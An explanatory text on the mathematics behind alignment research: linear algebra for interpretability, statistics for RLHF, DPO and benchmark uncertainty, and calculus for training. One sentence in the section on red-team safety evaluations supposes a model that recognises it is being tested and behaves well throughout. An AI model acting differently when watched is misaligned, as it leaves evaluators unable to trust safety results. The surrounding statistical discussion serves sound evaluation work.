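*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies this to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and interprets the singular vectors as the directions a head reads from and writes to. It calls the reading directions the left singular vectors, but they are the right singular vectors in papers that write the matrix as W_O W_V. The labels differ because some papers write activations as rows and others as columns, which easily confuses people who move between papers. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) converts the singular vectors of heads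 in GPT-2 and a larger model, Pythia-6.9B, into token scores, which give a readable list of the words a head handles most strongly.

SVD can also separate several functions within one head. *Beyond Components* examines heads that earlier researchers had assigned a single role, such as "name mover", and finds several overlapping subfunctions along different singular directions. In its experiments, scaling and swapping individual directions changes whether the model predicts a male or female pronoun. Some directions remained hard to interpret. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) applies SVD to both a head's scoring matrix and W_O W_V. In its account, information passes between two tokens when together they match a pair of singular vectors of the scoring matrix and the source token also matches a reading direction of W_O W_V, all with large singular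 values.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is SVD applied to data. The researcher collects activations as the rows of a table, subtracts their average from each row and decomposes the result. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, the next is the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. PCA appears in much of the recent work on how models represent quantities, though Nanda and Smith do not mention it.

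A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M if Mv = λv for some number λ, its eigenvalue, so M only stretches, shrinks or flips it. Eigenvectors are defined only when M's inputs and outputs belong to the same space. The one-dimensional head meets this condition because it reads from and writes to the same stream. It sends (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0), so its one non-zero eigenvalue is 2.

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to look for attention heads that copy. They multiplied out the path from input tokens through a head to the scores for output tokens, which gives a matrix of about 50,000 by 50,000. If an eigenvalue is positive, some combination of tokens raises its own scores. Random matrices have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model had mostly positive ones. The products AB and BA have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so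 one can multiply the factors in a different order and decompose a 64 by 64 matrix instead.

The eigenvalue test gives good evidence of copying, but it can be wrong. The matrix with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, yet it sends the first token, (1, 0), to (−1, 2), which lowers that token's own score and raises the other's. This can happen because its eigenvectors, (3, −2) and (1, −1), are not perpendicular. SVD is safer for examining a matrix in general, partly because singular vectors are always perpendicular.

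### Why so many directions fit

A space of 768 dimensions can contain at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model has to represent far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, it represents them as directions that are nearly perpendicular.

In a high-dimensional space, an extra direction can be nearly perpendicular to every axis, which is impossible in three dimensions. If you add a fourth unit vector to the three axes, the squares of its dot products with them add up to 1, so at least one dot product has a size of 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 or more. The new vector is therefore within 55 degrees of some axis. In 768 dimensions, a unit vector spread evenly over all the axes has a dot product of only 1/√768 ≈ 0.036 with each, so it is about 88 degrees from every axis.

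Random directions behave in much the same way. If we rotate the space so that the first of two random unit vectors is (1, 0, 0, …), their dot product is the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The typical size of the dot product is therefore 1/√d, or 0.036 when d is 768. Only 10 per cent of random pairs have a dot product between −0.1 and 0.1 in three dimensions, compared with more than 99 per cent in 768 dimensions.

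With many vectors, some pairs will overlap more than this by chance. For N random directions, the largest overlap that a given direction has with any other is roughly

√(2 ln N / d)

The logarithm makes this grow very slowly. For 16,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the formula gives about 0.16, and the more exact calculation in *How much superposition is there*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, gives 0.14. With 8,192 dimensions, the width of some large open models, the formula gives only 0.09 for ten trillion directions. The post also finds almost no difference between random placement and the best possible arrangement, so a model would gain little from arranging its directions carefully.

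The drawback is that features interfere with each other. Suppose 50 other features are active with strength 1, each in a random direction. Reading one feature with a dot product then picks up noise of about √50 × 0.036 ≈ 0.26. With 768 other features active, the noise would be about 1, as large as the signal. The scheme therefore works only if few features are active at a time. *Some costs of superposition*, another LessWrong post, examines this limit. Sparse autoencoders, the best-known sparse coding method, also rely on few features being active at a time. They are small networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and are trained to express each activation as a sum of only a few of them.

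This proves that there is room for superposition. Whether trained models use it is an empirical question, but it would at least be very useful, because a model's neurons far outnumber the stream's dimensions. A feedforward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues count about 100 times as many neurons as stream dimensions in the first half of a 50-layer model, and the same number in the second half.

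### Features that need more than one direction

Probes, steering vectors and superposition all treat a concept as a single direction, which is not enough for some concepts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that the strong claim, that every feature is a single direction, is almost certainly false. It also finds abundant evidence that a direction approximates some features well over a useful range.

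Days of the week are a simple counterexample, because on a line Sunday would be as far as possible from Monday. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) cites earlier work which found that models place the days on a circle and add days by rotating it. With seven days, each step is about 51.4 degrees. If Monday is at 0, Friday is at 205.7 degrees. Adding five days adds 257.1 degrees, which gives 462.9, or 102.9 after subtracting a full turn, and this is the position of Wednesday. Rotation by an angle θ is multiplication by the matrix with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ), so the computation is still linear, but it needs two dimensions.

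The most detailed case is Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. To do this, the model must keep count of the characters in the current line. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA. They needed six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of the variation in these averages, which formed a twisting curve. Changing the activations within those six dimensions changed where the model broke the line. A linear probe also predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, meaning that it accounted for 98.5 per cent of the variation in the count, so a probe's success does not show that a model stores a quantity along one direction.

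The extra dimensions help the model detect when a line is nearly full, which requires comparing the character count with the line width. If each were a number along a single direction, a dot product could only multiply them, and the result would keep rising without marking the end of the line. With a curve, an attention head can rotate one set of vectors so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The probe directions for count and width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 in the residual stream, but close to 1 for the matching pairs after multiplication by the head's matrices. Several heads do this with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs gives a more precise estimate than any one head.

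Berdnikov and Liokumovich (the latter teaches the Fields Institute's course) found a sphere in the activations of open models that roughly matches the positions of objects in the night sky. They gave seven models 25 prompts about what lies close to each of 188 objects. They reduced the activations to their first eight principal components, then fitted a linear regression from these to the objects' positions on a unit sphere, each time leaving out the object they wanted to predict. In six of the models, the regression at best explained 65 to 85 per cent of the variation, with typical errors of 12 to 21 degrees, roughly the radius of a constellation. On general prompts about the same objects, the signal almost vanished from the leading components. The models' knowledge of the coordinates is also much more accurate than this, so it is unclear what the sphere is used for.

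Curves also affect steering, because a straight line between two points on a curve can pass through activations that the model rarely has. For example, the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) passes through (0.5, 0.5), which is inside the unit circle that both points lie on. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that moving step by step along such a curve, for instance through colours or temperatures, changes the output smoothly.

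Mathematicians call these curves and surfaces manifolds. The papers here mostly use PCA, regression, rotations and cosine similarity. A learner who knows those methods and has a rough idea of what a manifold is can follow the main results without a graduate course in geometry.

### Taking the weights apart

Other recent work decomposes a model's weights instead of its activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes how early versions of the method split a network into components that were each as large as the network itself, which took a lot of compute. Later versions use rank-one matrices.

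*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) compares its method to SVD. Both write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, but the paper's method allows more pieces than the matrix's rank, and its pieces need not be perpendicular. For example, the two-dimensional identity matrix has rank 2, and SVD splits it into two perpendicular pieces, though any perpendicular pair would work equally well. The same matrix also equals 2/3 of the sum of three rank-one matrices uuᵀ, where the vectors u are unit vectors 120 degrees apart. If the model had three features in those directions, SVD would miss them.

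Many sets of pieces add up to the original weights, so the method looks for one in which only a few pieces are necessary for any given input. To check that the others are unnecessary, it searches for the combination of removals that would damage the output most. The team applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Most pieces of the attention layers spread over several heads, so decomposing one head at a time can split a single computation into fragments. The team also used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

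The method takes a lot of computing power. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduce the computation in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* by decomposing only the weights that process chosen inputs. They extracted the part of a small model that handles CSS, a language for styling web pages, using about 7 per cent of the computation a full decomposition needs. These models are still tiny by current standards. Running such a method requires a good grasp of rank and SVD, and inventing a better one requires deriving what a new criterion will favour.

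### How well to know each topic, and what to postpone

The levels below are based on what each method computes. Applying published methods mostly requires the second level (use), and developing new ones requires the third (derive) in several topics. Proving new theorems is rare in this strand outside groups such as ARC. Some methods also use gradients to trace effects through a model, which requires calculus.

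| Topic | Main use in interpretability | To apply methods | To develop methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot products and cosine similarity | Probes, steering, comparing features | Use | Derive |
| Basis and change of basis | Residual stream | Use | Derive |
| Matrix products and rank | Attention heads, links between layers | Use | Derive |
| Orthogonal matrices | Rotations, perpendicular features | Use | Derive |
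| SVD and PCA | Heads, curved features, weights | Use | Derive |
| Eigenvalues and eigenvectors | Tests for copying | Recognise | Use |
| High-dimensional geometry | Superposition | Recognise | Derive |
| Determinants by hand, row reduction | Seldom used | Recognise | Recognise |
| Jordan form | Almost never used | None | Recognise |

The topics in the last two rows can take up weeks of a standard university course, and Nanda and Smith list none of them. Row reduction is a way to solve linear equations by hand, but interpretability researchers usually have noisy data, so their equations have no exact solution and software finds the best approximate one. A few small row reduction exercises are still worthwhile because they show what it means for vectors to be independent.

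The determinant is the factor by which a square matrix changes volumes. A student could use one to check that the four happy and sad activations do not lie in a single plane, since the relevant determinant is −12, not 0. A library function for rank can check the same thing and also works for non-square matrices.

Jordan form deals with matrices that have too few independent eigenvectors to form a basis, such as the one with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Changing its last entry from 1 to 1.001 gives it a full set. Training sets weights to many decimal places, so a real model almost never has a weight matrix that lacks a full set.

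## Probability and statistics for training and evaluating models

Training a model on human preferences and evaluating one on a few hundred questions both involve quantities that vary by chance. Most of this work relies on a few definitions, and each can be learned from an example with only two outcomes.

### Likelihood, variance and KL divergence

Suppose a model answers each question correctly with an unknown probability θ, independently of the others, and gets eight out of ten right. The likelihood of θ is the probability of that exact sequence of results if θ were the true value:

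L(θ) = θ⁸(1 − θ)²

The likelihood L = θ⁸(1 − θ)² is about 0.00098 for θ = 0.5 and 0.0067 for θ = 0.8. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the θ that makes L largest. The logarithm of L is 8 ln θ + 2 ln(1 − θ), and its derivative, 8/θ − 2/(1 − θ), is zero at θ = 0.8. The estimate here is the share of correct answers, and the same method sets the weights of a language model.

The variance of a random variable is the expected squared distance from its expectation. For a question scored 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise, the variance is θ(1 − θ), which is 0.16 when θ = 0.8. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is 0.4 in this example.

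The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate. It measures how much the estimate would vary if someone repeated the test with fresh questions. Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the average is √(θ(1 − θ)/n). For ten questions and θ = 0.8, it is about 0.13, or 13 percentage points.

KL divergence measures how far a probability distribution P is from another distribution Q:

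KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y))

If P gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and Q gives each 0.5, then KL(P‖Q) = 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.193, while KL(Q‖P) ≈ 0.223, so the measure is not symmetric. When P is true, each observation favours P over Q by 0.193 on average, on a logarithmic scale. The two likelihoods above differ by a factor of about 6.9, and the natural logarithm of 6.9 is 1.93, which is ten times 0.193.

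KL divergence is never negative. Since ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, −KL(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(Q/P) ≤ Σ P(Q/P − 1) = ΣQ − ΣP = 0. Equality holds only when P and Q are the same.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

In RLHF, a reward model gives each answer y a score r(y). Researchers call the trained model's distribution over answers its policy, π, and compare it with a reference policy, π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage. Training aims to maximise

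J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where the expectation is over answers from π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution:

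π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof that needs only the definition of KL divergence. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives

r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Substituting this for r(y) in J makes the terms in π_ref cancel, which leaves

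J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is at most zero and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best policy.

If two answers have equal reference probabilities and rewards of 1 and 0, then with β = 1 their weights are proportional to e and 1, so the policy gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The objective is then about 0.62. It would be 0.5 if the policy matched the reference, and 0.31 if it always gave the better answer. With β = 0.1, the weights are proportional to e¹⁰ and 1, and the better answer gets a probability of 0.99995.

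The optimum also depends on the reference. If the reference gives the better answer a probability of 0.01, the optimum gives it only 0.027 with β = 1, but 0.9955 with β = 0.1.

The solution has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which the probability of a hypothesis after seeing evidence is proportional to its earlier probability (the prior) times the likelihood of the evidence. The reference policy acts as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) develops this interpretation, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses it to argue about alignment by treating a trained model as an updated version of the pretrained one. The match with Bayes' rule is exact for the optimal policy, but real training may stop well short of that policy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also notes that using an explicit KL penalty often gives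 much the same result as stopping training once the policy has moved a set KL distance.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rewards usually come from comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two answers have rewards of 1 and 0, the person chooses the better one 73 per cent of the time. In standard RLHF, developers fit the reward model to people's choices by maximum likelihood, then use it to provide the reward for reinforcement learning.

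Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines these two stages. It replaces each reward with β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt and cancels in the difference. The loss for a comparison in which a person preferred y₁ is therefore

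−ln σ(β ln(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β ln(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)))

Before training, π equals π_ref, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. In the two-answer example with β = 1, a policy that gives the answers probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 makes the difference 1 and the loss 0.31. If people choose the first answer 73 per cent of the time, the average loss is lowest at this policy, which is also optimal for rewards of 1 and 0. If the data contain only one comparison, which the first answer won, the loss keeps falling as that answer's probability approaches 1. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the same steps compactly.

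In the original experiments, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the reinforcement learning methods it was compared with. Reinforcement learning is still central in 2026, in RLHF and in later training on problems with checkable answers. Developers of the strongest models publish few details, so it is hard to say which of them also use DPO or keep an explicit KL penalty. The derivation is useful either way, because it shows what β does and what changing the objective would affect.

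### A benchmark score is an estimate

Suppose model A answers 160 of 200 questions correctly. Its score is 80 per cent, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 74.5 to 85.5. Across many tests, about 95 per cent of intervals built this way would contain the true value.

The "true value" here is the score the model would get on a much larger population of similar questions. Miller states this assumption explicitly in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by NIST, the American standards agency, calls this "generalised accuracy" and distinguishes it from accuracy on the benchmark's own questions. If only those 200 questions matter and the model always gives the same answers, the score has no sampling error.

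Model B scores 84 per cent, with a standard error of 2.6 points. If the two scores were independent, their variances would add, and the standard error of the difference would be √(2.8² + 2.6²) ≈ 3.8 points. The 4-point gap would be about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

But both models answered the same questions, and models tend to fail on the same ones. Miller gives a formula that takes the correlation between their scores into account:

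SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.7, this gives 2.1 points, so the gap is about 1.9 standard errors. The following results have that correlation:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 155 | 5 |
| **A wrong** | 13 | 27 |

Only the 18 questions on which the models differ help to tell which is better, and B won 13 of them. If the models were equally good, each of these questions would be like a fair coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen 9.6 per cent of the time. The bell-curve approximation gives about 6 per cent. Both are above the conventional 5 per cent threshold, so the evidence for B is suggestive at best.

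A correlation of 0.7 is higher than usual. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many thousands of pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about as large as the standard error of a single score. For two models with similar scores, this implies a correlation of about 0.5. B's lead would then be only 1.5 standard errors.

### How many questions an evaluation needs

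Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size. For 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent threshold, the required number of questions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the difference on one question) / (gap)²

In the example the variance is 0.089, so detecting a gap of 4 points takes about 440 questions, or about 1,440 if the models answer different questions. Miller calculates that a case with a gap of 3 points needs 969 questions, and so suggests at least 1,000 for new evaluations.

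Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied this standard to two public leaderboards. On one, 11 of 40 pairs of models were too close to tell apart with the number of questions used. On the other, 4 of the 9 pairs of neighbours in the top ten were too close, even with 12,032 questions. Kotawala also found that three of the five standard tools and formulas tested return a number of questions for one model alone, and users who simply multiply it by one minus the correlation get half the questions they need.

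Evaluators can also reduce noise by asking each question several times and averaging the results. Wang separates prediction noise, which arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging reduces only the prediction noise. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, the gap between two typical models must be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, but only 2 to 4 points in a paired comparison with averaging. Miller warns against reducing noise by lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are), because this changes the behaviour under test.

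### Questions that come in groups

The standard formulas assume independent questions, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or make variants from one template. A model that misunderstands the passage may then fail all its questions together. If each group has m questions whose scores have a correlation of ρ within the group, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

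1 + (m − 1)ρ

If model A's 200 questions came in 40 groups of five with ρ = 0.5, the design effect would be 3, and the standard error would rise from 2.8 to 4.9 points. The test would be as informative as 67 independent questions.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this with a small model on school mathematics problems made from templates. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points on 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points on ten problems from each of ten templates. The ratio was about 3.5, higher than the 2.8 predicted by the simple formula, because the 100 templates were a large part of the available pool, so samples of them overlapped and varied less than independent samples would. For programming tasks from the same software repository, ρ was only about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave only as much information as about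 26 chosen at random.

One remedy is to calculate the standard error from whole groups instead of single questions. Miller did this for three benchmarks, and on one of them the standard error was three times the ordinary one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to paraphrases by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. This works badly with few groups. In Qiu's experiment with ten templates, resampling the templates gave 95 per cent intervals that contained the true score only 85 per cent of the time. Using an estimate of ρ from earlier results on other questions gave much better intervals.

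### Small tests and rare failures

If a model gets all 20 questions of a small test right, the standard formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0/20) = 0, as if the result were certain. Confidence intervals based on this formula use a bell-curve approximation, which is justified by the central limit theorem (CLT). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In its simulations, nominal 95 per cent intervals from the standard formula contained the true accuracy only 92.5 per cent of the time even with 100 questions.

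They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an adjusted formula available in standard software. For 20 correct answers out of 20, both have a lower end of about 84 per cent. For model A's 160 out of 200, the Wilson interval runs from 73.9 to 85.0 per cent, so the choice of method hardly matters there.

The Bayesian method starts with a distribution over possible accuracies and updates it with the results. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 starts out equally plausible, the distribution after s successes and f failures is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), and a short line of code can compute an interval from it. The starting distribution affects the interval most when there are few data.

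Bayesian updating is especially useful in safety tests that find no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change an evaluator's beliefs. Suppose the evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to produce harmful output on 1 in 100 prompts or 1 in 200. After 520 prompts with no harmful output, the ratio of the likelihoods is

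(0.99/0.995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.073

and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 to 7 per cent. If the two possible rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44 per cent. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 clean results could not halve the odds when the higher rate is below about 14 in a million.

A more discriminating test needs far fewer trials. If an attack would succeed against an unsafe model 90 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent of the time, a single failed attack multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. Repeated trials add evidence in this way only if they are approximately independent, which they are not if the model recognises the test and behaves well throughout.

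### Many comparisons and unreliable judges

With a significance threshold of 5 per cent, one in 20 comparisons between equally good models will appear significant. Four models make six pairs, so if the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26 per cent. They are not independent, because each model appears in three pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports at least one false positive in 19 per cent of simulations of four equally good models. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4 per cent.

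Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. For one of those three, another reasonable method gave a p-value of 0.0034, just above the corrected threshold of 0.0033, so whether that pair differs significantly depends on an arbitrary choice of method.

When an AI model grades the answers, the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions add uncertainty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that in applications to safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent too small. Adding more questions does not remove this uncertainty, because the same judge grades all of them.

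### How often published evaluations report uncertainty

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately, and practice may have improved since, but 16 per cent is low enough that error bars were clearly the exception.

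There is less evidence about alignment research, which accounted for only 8 per cent of the benchmarks in that review. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a pilot audit of ten papers, all coded by one person. The papers often acknowledged limitations in prose but rarely reported uncertainty in a structured form.

A newcomer who knows modest statistics can improve published work in this area. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that uses decades-old methods to produce confidence intervals, paired tests and corrected comparisons from an evaluation's question-by-question results. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025), written after eight months of maintaining one, advises against trusting single runs or comparisons of averages alone.

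### Graphical and causal models

A graphical model is a diagram in which each variable is a point, and arrows run to it from the variables that its distribution directly depends on. In an evaluation, a question's difficulty d has arrows to both models' scores, a and b. The diagram stands for a formula:

P(d, a, b) = P(d) P(a|d) P(b|d)

Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each answer every easy question correctly and 60 per cent of the hard ones, and their results are independent among questions of the same difficulty. Each model scores 80 per cent overall. Both are right on 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 68 per cent of questions, more than the 64 per cent expected if their results were independent across the whole test. The correlation in paired comparisons comes from both models doing worse on the same hard questions.

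Hierarchical models extend the diagram to questions within tasks and tasks within subjects. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in which the UK AI Security Institute uses them for evaluations that are complex and expensive to run. Leaving out a level can make estimates less precise. When Mandujano Reyes added individual questions to a statistical model that already included subjects, the standard error of a difference between the AI models being compared fell from 1.57 points to 1.30.

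Graphical models also help with reading theory. The Bayesian account of RLHF adds a variable for whether an answer is "optimal", then conditions on the answer being optimal to get a distribution over answers. Approximating this distribution with a simpler one is called variational inference, and the proof of the KL-penalised optimum is an example of its central argument.

Causal models add a rule for what happens when someone sets a variable directly. Suppose half of all prompts are harmful, and a model refuses 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. One of its internal features is also active on 90 per cent of harmful prompts and 10 per cent of harmless ones, but has no effect on refusal. The model then refuses 82 per cent of prompts when the feature is active and 18 per cent when it is not, so a probe would pick the feature out as a predictor of refusal. But if a researcher steers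 the model by switching the feature on for every prompt, it still refuses 50 per cent, the same as with the feature off.

Researchers in the theory of agents add points for decisions and goals to causal diagrams to work out when an agent has an incentive to influence something, such as its users' preferences. Most experimental work only requires being able to draw a basic causal diagram, spot common causes and distinguish observing from intervening.

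### What level each topic needs

None of this requires measure theory. A model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum answer length has finitely many possible answers, so every expectation over them is an ordinary sum. The continuous distributions in evaluation statistics require only basic integrals. Measure theory becomes useful for proofs about infinite sequences or very general spaces, which are more common in learning theory and the theory of agents.

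The levels below are for people who design experiments or change methods. An engineer who only runs published training code usually needs only "use" where the table lists "derive".

| Topic | Training with feedback | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and maximum likelihood | Derive | Use |
| Variance and standard error | Use | Derive |
| KL divergence | Derive | Recognise |
| KL-penalised optimum and DPO | Derive | Recognise |
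| Paired comparisons and sample size | Use | Derive |
| Clustering and multiple comparisons | Recognise | Use |
| Bayesian updating | Use | Use |
| Hierarchical models | Recognise | Use |
| Graphical and causal models | Recognise | Recognise |
| Measure theory | None | None |

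## Calculus and optimisation for training and explaining models

The calculus used in alignment work is nearly all differentiation, with a little integration. Developers use derivatives to decide how to change a model's weights, and researchers use them to predict the effects of other changes without making them.

### The chain rule and backpropagation

For functions of one variable, the chain rule multiplies rates. If h changes three times as fast as w, and L changes twice as fast as h, then L changes six times as fast as w. When w affects L through two intermediate quantities, y₁ and y₂, the contributions of the two paths add up:

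dL/dw = ∂L/∂y₁ × dy₁/dw + ∂L/∂y₂ × dy₂/dw

The symbol ∂ marks a rate of change for one input while the others stay fixed.

A network with one input x, one hidden unit h and two outputs is enough to show the rule at work:

h = max(0, wx), y₁ = uh, y₂ = vh

Let x = 2, w = 1.5, u = 1 and v = −1. Then h = 3 and the outputs are 3 and −3. If the correct outputs are 1 and −2, the errors are 2 and −1. Let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors, which is 2.5. Backpropagation starts from the loss and works towards the input:

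- The derivative for each output is its error, 2 or −1.
- The derivative for u is 2 × 3 = 6, and for v it is −1 × 3 = −3.
- The hidden unit affects both outputs, so its derivative is 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3.
- The derivative for w is 3 × 1 × 2 = 6. The 1 is the slope of max(0, wx) when wx is positive, and the 2 is the input.

Raising w to 1.51 gives a loss of 2.5604, an increase of about 6 × 0.01, as predicted.

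The method saves work by computing the hidden unit's derivative, 3, only once. If the unit had a thousand inputs, the derivative for each of its weights would be 3 times the matching input. One backward pass therefore gives the derivative for every weight, whereas changing the weights one at a time would take a separate run for each. In a layer with many units, adding up the paths is the same as multiplying the errors by the transpose of the weight matrix.

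Software libraries such as PyTorch do all this by automatic differentiation, which *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin and Pearlmutter, 2015) describes as similar to backpropagation but more general, and able to work on ordinary computer programs. Understanding the idea takes little mathematics. An earlier tutorial, *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (Baydin and Pearlmutter, 2014), assumes elementary differential calculus and no linear algebra.

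With automatic differentiation, researchers don't have to derive gradients or code them by hand. They still have to choose what to differentiate, decide which quantities to hold constant, and notice when a correct derivative is useless. If w were −1.5 in the example, the hidden unit would output 0, and the software would return a derivative of 0 for w, without a warning, however large the errors were. Automatic differentiation also cannot differentiate through a random choice of token or a person's rating of an answer, so reinforcement learning needs another method.

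### Policy gradients and baselines

Suppose a model with parameters θ gives answer y with probability π(y), and the answer earns a reward r(y). The expected reward is a sum over answers, J = Σ π(y) r(y). Only π depends on θ, so

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y)

Nobody can compute this sum for a language model, because there are too many answers. It becomes usable with one fact about logarithms, ∇ ln π = ∇π/π, which means that ∇π = π ∇ ln π. Substituting gives

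∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ ln π(y) = E[r(y) ∇ ln π(y)]

This is an expectation over the model's own answers, so a developer can estimate it by sampling answers, scoring them and averaging. The reward can come from a person, a unit test or any other source, because the formula never differentiates it. The algorithm is called REINFORCE. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as maximum likelihood weighted by reward, meaning that the model trains on its own answers and those with higher reward count for more.

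The estimate can be very noisy. For example, suppose a model gives answer A with probability p = 0.9 and answer B otherwise, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The derivative of the log-probability with respect to θ is 1 − p = 0.1 for A and −p = −0.9 for B. If the reward is 10 for A and 9 for B, a sample of A gives an estimate of 10 × 0.1 = 1, and a sample of B gives 9 × (−0.9) = −8.1. The average is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8.1 = 0.09, which is the true gradient, but the standard deviation is 2.7, about 30 times as large.

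Developers reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline b from every reward. The average estimate stays the same, because

E[b ∇ ln π(y)] = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇ Σ π(y) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The proof requires that b does not depend on the sampled answer. If b is the expected reward, 9.9, the two estimates become 0.01 and 0.81. Their average is still 0.09, but their standard deviation falls to 0.24.

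*The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives the exact optimal baseline, an average of the rewards weighted by the squared length of ∇ ln π. In the example this is 9.1, and both samples then give exactly 0.09. Some papers, among them *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), simplify by calling the expected reward the optimal baseline. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) explains that most methods ignore the weights because they take a lot of computation. A badly chosen baseline, such as 30, would leave more noise than having no baseline.

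The main algorithms for training language models differ partly in their baselines. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second model to predict the reward, while group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. *BASIS* (2026) points out that both require extra computation. A researcher who understands the one-line proof above can check whether a proposed baseline is valid, which is probably the most common reason to need the derivation.

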